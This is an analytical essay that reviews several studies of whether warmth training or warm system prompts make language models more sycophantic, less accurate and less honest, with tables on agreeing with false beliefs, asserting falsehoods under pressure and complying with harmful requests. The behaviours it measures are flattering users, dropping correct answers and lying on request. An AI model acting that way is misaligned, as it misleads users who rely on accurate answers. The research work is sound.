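Its main fault seems to be that it gives short text higher scores. In a small set of handwritten examples, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while two sentences that expressed sympathy and offered to listen scored 0.091.

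This matters for the Oxford study because its warm models wrote shorter answers on the factual tests. If they also wrote shorter replies to the prompts used to measure warmth, some of the rise in their scores could come from length. The team also used the score to choose GPT-4o's learning rate, aiming to match the open models' gain in warmth. But models with equal scores may not be equally warm, so GPT-4o may have lost relatively little accuracy either because warmth affects it less or because it gained less warmth than the open models.

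In the Oxford team's own check, however, people rated the fine-tuned models' outputs as warmer than the originals'. Similarly, in 17 of 18 comparisons using Shi and colleagues' six preferred evaluators, the warm-trained model scored higher than both the original and the adaptive one. SocioT also gave all three warm models higher average scores than the originals, so it may still detect a broad change over many responses even though it often misjudges single pairs.

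Warmth training almost certainly made the models warmer, but how much warmer is far less certain. Comparing accuracy lost per unit of warmth would need a better scale, which for now probably means using human raters. Raters could compare pairs of responses to the same question, one from each model, and pick the warmer one. Researchers could then treat the models as matched if neither is picked clearly more than half the time.

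## Whether errors gather where users want agreement

Generic damage from fine-tuning should raise errors on every kind of question. If warmth conflicts with honesty, errors should rise most where the truth would disappoint the user, for example after the user has stated a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford compared their warm and original models with and without such pressure. The gap in errors between the models widened when users sounded sad or stated a false belief, but neither result clearly favours a conflict between warmth and honesty over generic damage.

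### Emotions and false beliefs in the Oxford tests

The team wrote five short statements for each of eight situations and added them to the test questions. The user was happy, sad or angry; felt close to the model, admired it or treated it as a tool; or had a lot or very little at stake. A sad user might write, "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Each question came with the same statement for every model.

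Including plain questions, there were nine kinds of message. The team sent each kind with and without a false belief, which the user expressed by either proposing a wrong answer or saying they didn't think the right one was correct. The team graded about 440,000 answers in total.

Warm models made more errors than the originals by:

- 7.43 pp on plain questions
- 5.24 pp when the user admired the model
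- 11.9 pp when the user was sad
- 11 pp when the user stated a false belief

Happiness, anger and closeness did not change the gap significantly. When a message contained both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 pp, compared with 6.8 pp for neither. (The 6.8 is the simple average and the 7.43 the regression estimate.)

The 11 pp figure pools all nine kinds of message, including the sad ones. The accuracies that Ibrahim and colleagues released in 2025 give a smaller gap of 8.6 pp for a false belief on its own. They also show how much the models differ (warm minus original, in pp):

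| Model | Plain | Sadness | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in two. The warm Mistral-Small made fewer errors with sad users (27.5%) than on plain questions (32.1%). The paper's p-value for sadness is below 0.001. But if each of the five models counts as one data point, the gap widened by an average of 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it might not widen in another model.

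In the most striking case, Llama-8b, warmth training barely affected accuracy on plain questions but lowered it by 13 percentage points when users expressed sadness, although the original model did equally well on both. Uniform damage would not produce that pattern. Irrelevance doesn't explain the effect of sad statements either, since happy and low-stakes statements are equally irrelevant to the question and barely changed the average gap between the warm and original models.

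Still, sadness is an odd test of a conflict between kindness and truth. One trivia question was which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in. The right answer, Algeria, would disappoint a sad user no more than a cheerful one. The warm models may have used their short answers to comfort the user and focused less on the question. Warmth training would then still have made them less accurate, but not by making them sacrifice the truth to please anyone. A user's false belief is a better test, because the truth is then unwelcome.

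### What the within-question comparison removes

A model that knows less will give more wrong answers whether or not the user suggests them. To separate these errors from sycophancy, the Oxford team asked each model the same questions with and without the false belief. Questions that a model gets wrong both times add equally to both error rates, so they cancel:

belief-driven errors = E(belief) − E(no belief)

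When the message contained no other social statement, adding a false belief raised the original models' average error rate by 4.9 percentage points, from 18.7% to 23.5%. It raised the warm models' rate by 6.7 points, from 25.4% to 32.1%. The difference between these increases, 1.8 points, is the extra sycophancy after warmth training.

This may be an underestimate, because the warm models had fewer right answers to lose. The original models lost a net 6.0% of the answers they got right without the belief, and the warm models lost 9.0%.

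But the comparison can also count ordinary damage as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that whether an answer changes depends both on how hard the user's claim pushes the model and on how firmly the model held the answer. They measure the two separately on multiple-choice questions:

- lead = log [P(right answer) / P(suggested wrong answer)]
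- push = lead before the claim − lead after it

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the user's suggested answer 5%, a lead of 2.9 in log-odds. After fine-tuning, these become 70% and 20%, a lead of 1.25. Both versions choose the right answer on the plain question. If the user's claim reduces both leads by 2, only the fine-tuned model changes its answer. The Oxford method would record more sycophancy in the fine-tuned model, even though the claim had the same influence on both.

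To avoid this, Yao and colleagues sort questions into five groups by lead and compare models' responses within each group. Researchers could do the same with warm and neutral versions of the open Oxford models. If a user's false belief swayed the warm model more than the neutral one at the same lead, weaker knowledge would not explain the difference.

### The gap on plain questions

The average error gap between warmth-trained and original models was 11.9 percentage points when users expressed sadness and 7.43 points on plain questions, so more than 60% of the gap was present without the sadness. If the errors came simply from a conflict between warmth and honesty, we wouldn't expect them on plain questions, where a correct answer would disappoint nobody.

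The hypothesis could still hold if warmth training teaches a model to treat every user as someone who needs pleasing. But it would then predict errors everywhere, as generic damage does, and this test couldn't distinguish the two. Evidence for a conflict between warmth and accuracy has to come from the extra errors under social pressure, which in the regressions are about 4.5 percentage points when users express sadness and 3.4 when they state false beliefs.

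### Percentage points and odds

Part of that extra gap could come from measuring it in percentage points (pp). The Oxford log-odds shift of 0.4266 adds 7.7 pp to an error rate of 20% and 10.5 pp to one of 40%. Anything that makes questions harder for all models can therefore widen the gap in percentage points, even if warmth training's effect on the odds stays the same.

The averages over the five models show where this matters:

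| Message | Original errors | Warm errors | Gap (pp) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 | 0.40 |
| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% | 11.3 | 0.61 |
| False belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 | 0.43 |
| Both | 24.2% | 38.9% | 14.7 | 0.69 |

The scale does not explain the sadness result. The original models' error rate was almost the same with and without sad statements, but the shift in log-odds grew by half when sad statements were added.

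False beliefs stated by the user, by contrast, made the questions harder for the original models too. The gap between the warm and original models in the log-odds of an error barely grew, from 0.40 to 0.43. The warm models made 36% more errors than the originals on plain questions and 37% more when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford paper's claim that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs therefore doesn't show by itself that they are more sycophantic, since their errors increase by a similar ratio on plain questions.

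The study tests this with interaction terms in its regressions, which let warmth training's effect on the log-odds of an error differ between conditions. The interaction term for sadness is 0.266 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.336) in the appendix to the 2025 version. Warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5 on plain questions and by 2.0 with sad users.

The interaction between warmth and false beliefs appears to be 0.114, about half the 0.220 that the appendix lists for warm models facing a false belief. The appendix also lists 0.106 for warm models without one, and both figures seem to add to a general warmth term of 0.326, giving totals of 0.546 and 0.432, which differ by 0.114. This reading fits the main result, because 0.432 is close to the 0.4266 that the team found on plain questions.

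An interaction of 0.114 is still above zero. Across all nine kinds of message, the gap grew from 7.6 percentage points without a false belief to 11.0 with one. If the log-odds shift had stayed at 0.432, the gap would still have grown to about 8.8 points, so measuring it in percentage points instead of log-odds accounts for roughly a third of the increase. The rest seems to come mostly from messages that combined a false belief with another social statement, since a false belief alone added so little.

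Log-odds may not be the right scale either, since generic damage might not shift them evenly. But a result that is large on one scale and nearly vanishes on another is weak evidence for a special mechanism. The sadness result remains when measured in log-odds, at least on average, while the result for false beliefs alone mostly disappears.

### Sycophancy from ordinary training

Even a genuine rise in sycophancy would not have to come from warmth. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with later versions, including the one produced by SFT on general instruction data. These are the sycophancy rates before and after SFT:

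| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.4% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 84.8% |
| Flattering or indirect advice | 41.2% → 76.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |
| Dropping right answers when challenged | 65.9% → 53.4% | 78.4% → 60.5% | 59.0% → 50.9% |

Flattery and agreement with users' opinions rose in all three models before developers trained them on human preferences, and the developers were not training for warmth in particular. Supervised fine-tuning does not explain all of the rise, since SmolLM3 gained most of its agreement with opinions in an intermediate stage before fine-tuning.

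The third test is the closest to the Oxford one because it has right and wrong answers, and sycophancy fell on it. The intermediate stage complicates this result too, because SmolLM3's rate had dropped to 24.5% by then and SFT brought it back up to 53.4%.

Yao and colleagues, by contrast, tested 13 versions of open models and found that base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Under the same objection, every later version gave up right answers more often than its base did. Differences in method may explain why the two teams' results disagree. Yang's team used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals and had a model judge the written replies, while Yao's team offered lettered options. In Yao's tests, even base models deferred to the user's claim when it came in the same message as the question, as in the Oxford tests.

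Both studies concern the long training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they are weak evidence of how much a short fine-tuning run on a finished assistant would raise sycophancy. The INSAIT models are a closer comparison. Training on unedited ShareGPT responses made two of the three agree with users' opinions about 2 percentage points more often, slightly more than sampling error would normally produce.

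One finding in Yang and colleagues' study suggests a link with warmth. They identified a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different training datasets activated it. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Friendly wording and agreement may therefore overlap inside these models, which would fit the trait-conflict hypothesis. But the high-scoring datasets also contained more subjective material and more descriptions of named people, so the friendly words may not explain the scores.

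### Results that point the other way

Shi and colleagues at INSAIT built a test called EMOFACT to see how emotional wording affects accuracy and honesty. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate statement before or after each one, producing 13,312 prompts. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and two fine-tuned versions of each, one warm and one with a tone adapted to the task. They fine-tuned these versions on a smaller dataset matched to the benchmarks instead of ShareGPT.

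On average, emotional wording raised all six models' scores on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The warm models gained 9 points each, compared with 11 and 9 for the originals, so emotional wording did not make the warm models noticeably less honest relative to the originals. The adaptive DeepSeek model's result varied with the position of the emotional statement. It gained 11 points when the statement followed the question and lost half a point when it came first.

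A higher honesty score on this test may not mean better answers, because a model could pass by responding to the user's distress instead of writing the false content requested. The original Llama sometimes answered emotional medical questions by recommending crisis support, and its accuracy on Medical-o1 fell from 43% to 29%. Responding to distress could therefore raise a model's honesty score while lowering its accuracy on medical questions.

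On the four factual tests (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA and Medical-o1), emotional wording lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 pp in the original models and 2.5 pp in the warm ones. The Oxford result for all emotions together is close to this, with the gap between warm and original models widening by only 1.4 pp. The large Oxford effect is specific to sadness, which the EMOFACT averages combine with three other emotions.

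EMOFACT is also a weak test of whether warmth reduces accuracy, because these warm models were hardly warmer than the originals. They scored only 0.14 and 0.09 higher on INSAIT's five-point empathy scale, far smaller gains than warm training on ShareGPT produced. The questions also contained no added false beliefs.

The experimenter who trained the emoji and compliment models also tried, without success, to reproduce the Oxford comparison of answers to questions with and without a user's wrong answer. Adding the false belief improved about as many answers as it made worse, so there was little or no net sycophancy to measure. The experimenter did not have the Oxford code or data and acknowledged that the new attempt might be flawed.

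An answer could improve when a user states a false belief, because some answers change by chance whenever a model samples its words at random. The Oxford wording could also help the model, because a user who says "I don't think the answer is Algeria" has mentioned the right answer. The Oxford averages give only the net effect, so they don't show how many answers improved and how many got worse.

### The missing neutral control

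None of these experiments gave false beliefs and emotional statements to a warm model and a neutral model trained on the same conversations. With such a pair, researchers could calculate a difference-in-differences:

[E(warm, pressure) − E(neutral, pressure)] − [E(warm, plain) − E(neutral, plain)]

The first bracket is the net warmth effect under social pressure, and the second is the net warmth effect on plain questions. If fine-tuning makes any model easier to sway, the neutral model will be easier to sway too, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. Researchers should also repeat the calculation in log-odds, replacing each E with log [E / (1 − E)], to check that a positive result doesn't depend on the scale.

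The nearest available substitute is the cold control, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave the cold versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b the same beliefs and emotions. With the cold model in place of the neutral one, the formula gives:

| Pressure | Qwen-32b | Llama-70b |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +11.8 pp | +4.1 pp |
| False belief | +4.8 pp | −1.3 pp |
| Both | +19.0 pp | +2.7 pp |

With about 1,600 questions per condition, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. Sadness clearly hurt the warm Qwen-32b more than the cold one, which is the best evidence in either study that warm and cold training differ most under emotional pressure. For Llama-70b, the sadness result is borderline, and a false belief did not widen the gap.

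Cold training may have made these models less responsive to emotion than a neutral control would be, so the figures may overstate the effect of warmth. But the cold Qwen-32b model's error rate was within 1.3 pp of the original's in all four conditions, so its coldness can't explain much of the 11.8 pp unless it happened to offset damage from the training itself.

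## Warmth from instructions, without training

A developer can also make a model warm by telling it to be warm in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if warm instructions make a model less accurate, forgetting can't be the cause.

Prompting can support the trait-conflict hypothesis but can't rule it out. Even if a warm prompt does no harm, training could still create a link between warmth and error that the original model lacks. The size of the accuracy drop under a warm prompt also doesn't show how much of a trained model's drop comes from warmth, because prompting and training may not make a model equally warm.

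### The Oxford prompt test

Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o system prompts containing the warmth instructions from their training data. Accuracy fell less than after warmth training, and less consistently across models and tests. When users stated a false belief, however, it still fell by as much as 14 percentage points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b.

These are the worst results across several kinds of message, so the typical drop in accuracy was smaller. When a sad user stated a false belief, warmth training had lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by about twice as much as its worst drop from warmth instructions, but Llama-70b's by slightly less than its worst drop from instructions.

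The large accuracy losses under social pressure fit the trait-conflict hypothesis, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that finding similar effects with two methods points to a real trade-off. But they report no comparison with a neutral prompt, so the losses could come partly from giving a model a long list of instructions of any kind.

### Eight prompts on two models

Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four prompts range from no warmth to extreme warmth, and a fifth is the Oxford warmth prompt. The other three restrict warmth. The "selective" prompt allows it only on emotional topics, "accuracy first" puts correctness above warmth, and "guardrailed" adds rules against agreeing with false claims.

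| Prompt | Words | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 91.5% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Light | 41 | 89.6% | 74.0% | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Moderate | 48 | 87.8% | 74.0% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
| Extreme | 62 | 86.1% | 72.0% | 39.0% | 33.7% |
| Oxford warmth | 156 | 84.6% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| Selective | 67 | 90.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% | 46.0% |
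| Accuracy first | 71 | 88.6% | 73.0% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Guardrailed | 78 | 90.1% | 73.6% | 33.3% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell at every step from the baseline to the Oxford prompt. Its trivia score changed little until the Oxford prompt, which lowered it by 11.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the exact-match scoring. Llama's trivia score rose slightly under the same prompt, from 66.4% to 69.2%.

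The Oxford prompt raised Llama's mathematics score by 25.6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its reasoning. But the prompt halved Llama's score on Medical-o1 and lowered its scores on MedQA (from 55.0% to 42.6%) and TruthfulQA (from 74.3% to 57.9%).

The prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on these three tests by 12 to 22 pp, compared with 2 to 9 pp for warmth training on ShareGPT. The prompt also made Llama warmer than training did, with an empathy score of 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.28. A model's measured accuracy can therefore fall a lot without any change to its weights.

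The selective warmth prompt preserved most of the models' accuracy. GPT-4o-mini stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its baseline in mathematics and got its best trivia score, and Llama improved on both medical tests. But the prompt did not make GPT-4o-mini warmer. Its empathy score was 3.35, below its baseline of 3.67.

The accuracy-first prompt is better evidence that the two goals are compatible. It raised empathy slightly in both models, to about 3.8, and raised TruthfulQA scores by 3.3 pp in GPT-4o-mini and 5.6 pp in Llama. However, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell by 2.9 pp.

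The results on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, were mixed. The Oxford prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 12% to 44% and lowered Llama's from 50% to 38%. In this experiment, Shi and colleagues did not test factual questions with false beliefs added, the condition in which the Oxford team found its largest losses from prompting.

### Separating warmth from the length of the prompt

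Prompts have a confound of their own. A long instruction can distract a model from the question, or it can help the model organise its work. Write W for the effect of warmth on the error rate and P for the effect of any instructions of that length and detail. Then:

E(warm prompt) − E(short prompt) = W + P

P can be positive or negative. The control is a neutral prompt as long and detailed as the warm one, for example 156 words about punctuation and layout. If both prompts have the same P, then E(warm prompt) − E(neutral prompt) equals W.

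Shi and colleagues ran no such control, and their prompts get longer as they get warmer. The steady fall in GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score could therefore reflect prompt length as well as warmth. The two warmest prompts, the extreme prompt and the Oxford prompt, are also the only ones without a request for accurate answers.

Two comparisons within the experiment partly make up for the missing control. Llama had almost the same empathy score under the extreme and Oxford prompts (4.69 and 4.67), but its scores on TruthfulQA, MedQA and Medical-o1 were 9 to 12 percentage points lower under the Oxford prompt. Each gap is larger than its margin of error. The amount of warmth, at least as measured by answers to mental-health questions, doesn't explain these gaps. The Oxford prompt's length, detail or informal style might explain them.

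Llama scored 10 to 12 pp lower under the extreme prompt than under the selective one on the same three tests, and GPT-4o-mini scored 4.3 pp lower in mathematics. Prompt length can't explain these differences, because the extreme prompt has 62 words and the selective prompt has 67. The differences could come from warmth or from the selective prompt's instructions to correct wrong assumptions and never sacrifice accuracy.

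#### Personas that have nothing to do with warmth

Other studies show that P can be large. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told models to act either as experts in fields such as mathematics or in law-abiding roles such as a safety monitor. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona descriptions and 66.3% with the longest.

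By contrast, every persona improved the scores of models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning on reasoning, coding and science tasks, even when the persona's expertise was irrelevant. Hu and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the added context, an explanation similar to the one for Llama's higher mathematics score under the Oxford prompt.

A persona can also make a model worse at following formatting rules. Ji, Lee and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). The role lowered strict compliance with rules about things like word count and output format by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A warm persona could likewise lower scores on the INSAIT tests that require a fixed format.

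In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas of 50 to 100 words each, ranging from confrontational to accommodating. They tested the personas on 13 small models, using prompts in which a user states an opinion and seeks agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was strongest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.87.

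Most personas made the models less sycophantic than a generic assistant prompt did. Llama's score averaged 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 with the generic prompt, on a scale where 1 means always agreeing. Models were more sycophantic with agreeable personas than with disagreeable ones of similar length, although the characters may also differ in occupation and background. Comparing an agreeable persona only with the generic prompt could miss this difference.

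#### Writing a neutral prompt

Matching length is easy, but the replacement text can have its own effects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a study of how personas change models' beliefs, replaced facts about a persona with neutral facts of the same length. The persona's measured effect on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.88 with the persona's facts and 0.33 to 0.36 with the neutral ones, so more than a third of the apparent effect occurred without any information about the persona.

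*PsyAgent* (2026), a paper on giving models human-like personalities, describes a control prompt that was almost the same length as the full prompt, averaging 513.9 tokens against 514.3. The control's text came from mismatched profiles, so it could contradict the rest of the prompt and do harm for that reason. A control for warmth should avoid this problem by giving the model consistent instructions that it can follow on every question.

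### How a model's opening words steer its answer

The experimenter who trained the emoji and compliment models also instructed a model to add emojis or compliments. The instructions changed its behaviour towards delusional users more than training did. The experimenter ran each of the nine test conversations only once for this comparison, so the error bars are wide.

One possible reason is how models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt x and on everything the model has written so far:

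π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

When an answer opens by praising the user's insight, the model may become more likely to agree with the user than to correct them. The compliment training worked against this because it left the rest of each training answer unchanged, a safeguard that prompting alone lacks.

The experimenter suggests two explanations for the effects of warmth training, which could both be true. Training may bring out a sycophantic persona, or it may change only the tone, after which the model's own friendly words influence the rest of its answer. The prompting result fits the second explanation, but it could also occur because an instruction to pay compliments may imply that the user wants approval.

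Swapping the opening sentences would help show whether a warm model's errors come from its own opening words or from a persona changed by training. Researchers could have the original model continue from a warm model's first sentence, and have the warm model continue from a neutral one. If the opening words cause the errors, the original model should make more errors than it usually does, and the warm model fewer. If training changed the persona, the warm model should still make more errors than the original, even after a neutral opening. Errors caused by the opening words would also be easier to fix, since a developer could have the model give its answer before offering comfort.

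In longer conversations, a model's earlier replies could also steer it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a test that replaces those replies with neutral filler, in one version short and in another as long as the originals. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of removing the content from the effect of shortening the conversation.

### Current models told to put accuracy first

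Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested the trade-off in the opposite direction by telling models to prioritise accuracy and checking whether their replies became cold. They tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated user sends five messages and presses for agreement or shares something personal.

A judge model scored sycophancy separately from validation, meaning acknowledging the user's feelings and circumstances without necessarily endorsing their claims. With the accuracy prompt, sycophancy fell in all eight models, from 26–64% of the relevant scenarios, depending on the model, to 1–22%. Validation failures rose in all eight, significantly in five. In GPT-5.6-Sol, they rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

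When the model withheld sympathy, it was partly following the accuracy prompt, which prescribed a neutral tone and told it to note a reported feeling as reported, "nothing more".

Pulipaka and colleagues tried two shorter accuracy prompts on four of the models. A 60-word prompt produced much the same pattern as the original 1,559-word one, so length was not the main cause. A 164-word prompt explicitly allowed brief, specific acknowledgement, but it still raised validation failures from 6% to 32% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 1% to 16% in GPT-5.6-Sol. It did not raise them in Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both shorter prompts also asked for short replies, which leave less room for sympathy.

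The team then asked for honesty and proportionate warmth in a balanced prompt. The table gives failure rates under the baseline, balanced and accuracy prompts, in that order. The last column covers the 110 scenarios designed to test validation, in which users share feelings, effort or personal decisions.

| Model | Sycophancy | Validation failures | Sycophancy in validation scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
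| GPT-6-Astra | 27% → 8% → 3% | 1% → 0% → 15% | 15% → 15% → 5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% → 19% → 7% | 5% → 2% → 10% | 37% → 35% → 23% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% → 28% → 16% | 5% → 1% → 8% | 50% → 47% → 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% → 25% → 7% | 5% → 1% → 42% | 65% → 47% → 16% |

The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the main scenarios without increasing validation failures. A model can therefore become more honest without becoming less warm, at least when a developer asks for both. This result is close to a best case, because the team tuned the prompt by hand against the same rules the judge used for scoring.

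The balanced prompt had much less effect in the validation scenarios. It barely changed sycophancy in three of the four models, while the accuracy prompt reduced it by 9 to 21 percentage points. The team did not design these scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and with only 110 of them, the margin of error for each model is around 10 points. Still, this suggests that a trade-off can persist without training when users share something personal. The Oxford team similarly found larger losses in some models when users were sad.

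Only 6% of the sycophantic passages the judge quoted came from a model's first reply. The Oxford and INSAIT prompt tests used single questions, so they would miss failures that develop later in a conversation. These failures could come from the user's persistence or from the model's earlier replies, and FIGS doesn't separate the two.

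## Changing the data or the training method

If a developer can make a model just as warm by another method without losing accuracy, the conflict between warmth and accuracy is not inherent. If errors rise with warmth whatever the data or method, an inherent conflict is more likely. The comparison requires models that are about equally warm, because a method that adds little warmth should reduce accuracy little even if the trait-conflict hypothesis is true.

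### Training data that resembles the tests

Shi and colleagues also trained their three models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the skills in their benchmarks. The prompts covered mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and mental health, and some invited sycophancy. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once for a warm set and once for an adaptive set. The warm answers all followed the Oxford warmth prompt. The adaptive answers again varied in tone by subject and were warm only for mental health.

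Accuracy mostly held after warm training. On GSM8K, Llama fell from 39% to 38% and Qwen3 from 83% to 79%, while DeepSeek stayed at 82%. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen3's accuracy changed, from 82% to 80%. Across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points in the warm models and 1.9 in the adaptive models, compared with 5.9 after warm training on ShareGPT.

Shi and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy to the match between the training data and the tests. Some examples came from the benchmarks' own training questions, including those of GSM8K and MedQA. But none came from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, where accuracy also held, so practice on the same kind of question isn't the whole explanation. The training also used about 150 updates instead of 500, and new GPT-4o responses instead of old ChatGPT ones. Any of these changes could have reduced the loss of accuracy.

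The models also gained little warmth. Empathy barely rose in Llama and DeepSeek, and in Qwen3 it fell by 0.39 points on the five-point scale. The steady accuracy therefore shows that fine-tuning on a warm dataset need not reduce accuracy much, but it doesn't show that a much warmer model would be as accurate.

### Honesty fell where accuracy held

The exception was MASK, the test of honesty under pressure:

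| Model | Original | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 23 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek. Adaptive training lowered it by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek but raised it by 20 in Qwen3. With 125 questions, the margin of error on each warm-training drop is 11 to 12 points, so Llama's drop is clear, DeepSeek's is borderline and Qwen3's could be chance.

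The models could still answer factual questions but became more willing to assert falsehoods on request, which is the pattern a conflict specific to honesty would produce. The adaptive models were also more honest than the warm ones in all six comparisons across the two datasets, by an average of 17 percentage points on this dataset and 15 on ShareGPT.

But this experiment had no neutral version. On ShareGPT, the no-tone models scored even lower on MASK than the warm ones, so training without added warmth can also greatly reduce honesty. The adaptive set can't serve as a neutral version, because about 700 of its examples taught the model to be firm when a prompt invited agreement.

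Honesty also didn't fall in proportion to warmth. Shi and colleagues made Llama warmer in several ways, with these changes from the original model:

| Method | Empathy (five-point scale) | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Warm training on matched data | +0.14 | −23 pp |
| Warm training on ShareGPT | +0.81 | −8 pp |
| Oxford warmth prompt | +1.19 | −12 pp |
| Extreme warmth prompt | +1.21 | −2 pp |

The largest loss of honesty came with the smallest gain in warmth, so the table gives little evidence that warmth itself causes the loss. However, the empathy scores come only from mental-health questions and may not reflect warmth in other answers. The prompt that put accuracy before warmth raised Llama's honesty from 50% to 85% and slightly raised its empathy score.

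Some of the drop may come from the model becoming more obedient, because a model that refuses or evades a MASK request doesn't count as lying. Training on thousands of examples of fulfilled requests could make refusals less likely, whatever the tone of the examples.

### Warm replies to disagreeable users

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang examine compliance with harmful requests. They argue that warmth and compliance go together in ordinary chats because the chatbot never has to be warm while setting limits. To fix this, they rewrite the user's messages as blunt and sceptical, and the chatbot's responses as warm, calm and de-escalating.

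They chose disagreeable users after a pilot in which they fine-tuned Llama on ten sets of dialogues, one for each end of five personality traits. The set with disagreeable users left the model safest. The main experiments use the same model and safety test, so the other three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and SmolLM3-3B) are fairer evidence.

The first experiment compared four existing collections of emotional dialogue, with 1,431 examples from each. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection, Qwen fulfilled 75% of direct harmful requests, up from 40%. After training on dialogues with disagreeable users, it fulfilled 36%. But the collections differ in far more than the users' manners, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

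The second experiment used the same ShareGPT conversations throughout. The table shows the share of 300 direct harmful requests that each model fulfilled:

| Model | Original | Generic warmth | Disagreeable users, unedited responses | Disagreeable users, warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
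| Mistral | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

All four models complied less often under the full method (the last column) than under generic warmth training. On a separate set of 265 prompts, many of them manipulative, three models improved, but Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose from 32.1% to 37.7%. The paper's text reports that all four models improved on both tests, but its own figures for Qwen contradict this. Only three of the eight differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and two of those were in Llama.

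The third experiment used 1,000 mental-health conversations. The full method gave lower rates than generic warmth training on both tests in all four models. For example, SmolLM3 fulfilled 8% of direct harmful requests after the full method, compared with 25% after generic warmth training.

#### Was the safer model as warm?

All four models became warmer than their originals, as measured by a length-adjusted SocioT score. Compared with generic warmth training, Qwen gained more warmth, SmolLM3 gained about the same amount, and Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much. Part of the extra safety in Llama and Mistral could therefore come from their being less warm.

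That makes SmolLM3 the closest to an equal-warmth comparison. On the ShareGPT data, its rate of harmful compliance was 9 percentage points lower on the direct requests and 14 points lower on the manipulative ones. If the warmth score is right, this model could be safer without being less warm, so at least part of the safety loss was avoidable.

Whether the disagreeable users caused the improvement is less clear. For the full method, Cheung and Yang told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid "sycophantic agreement" with manipulative framing. The generic warmth prompt didn't include these instructions, which could account for the improvement even if the users had stayed polite.

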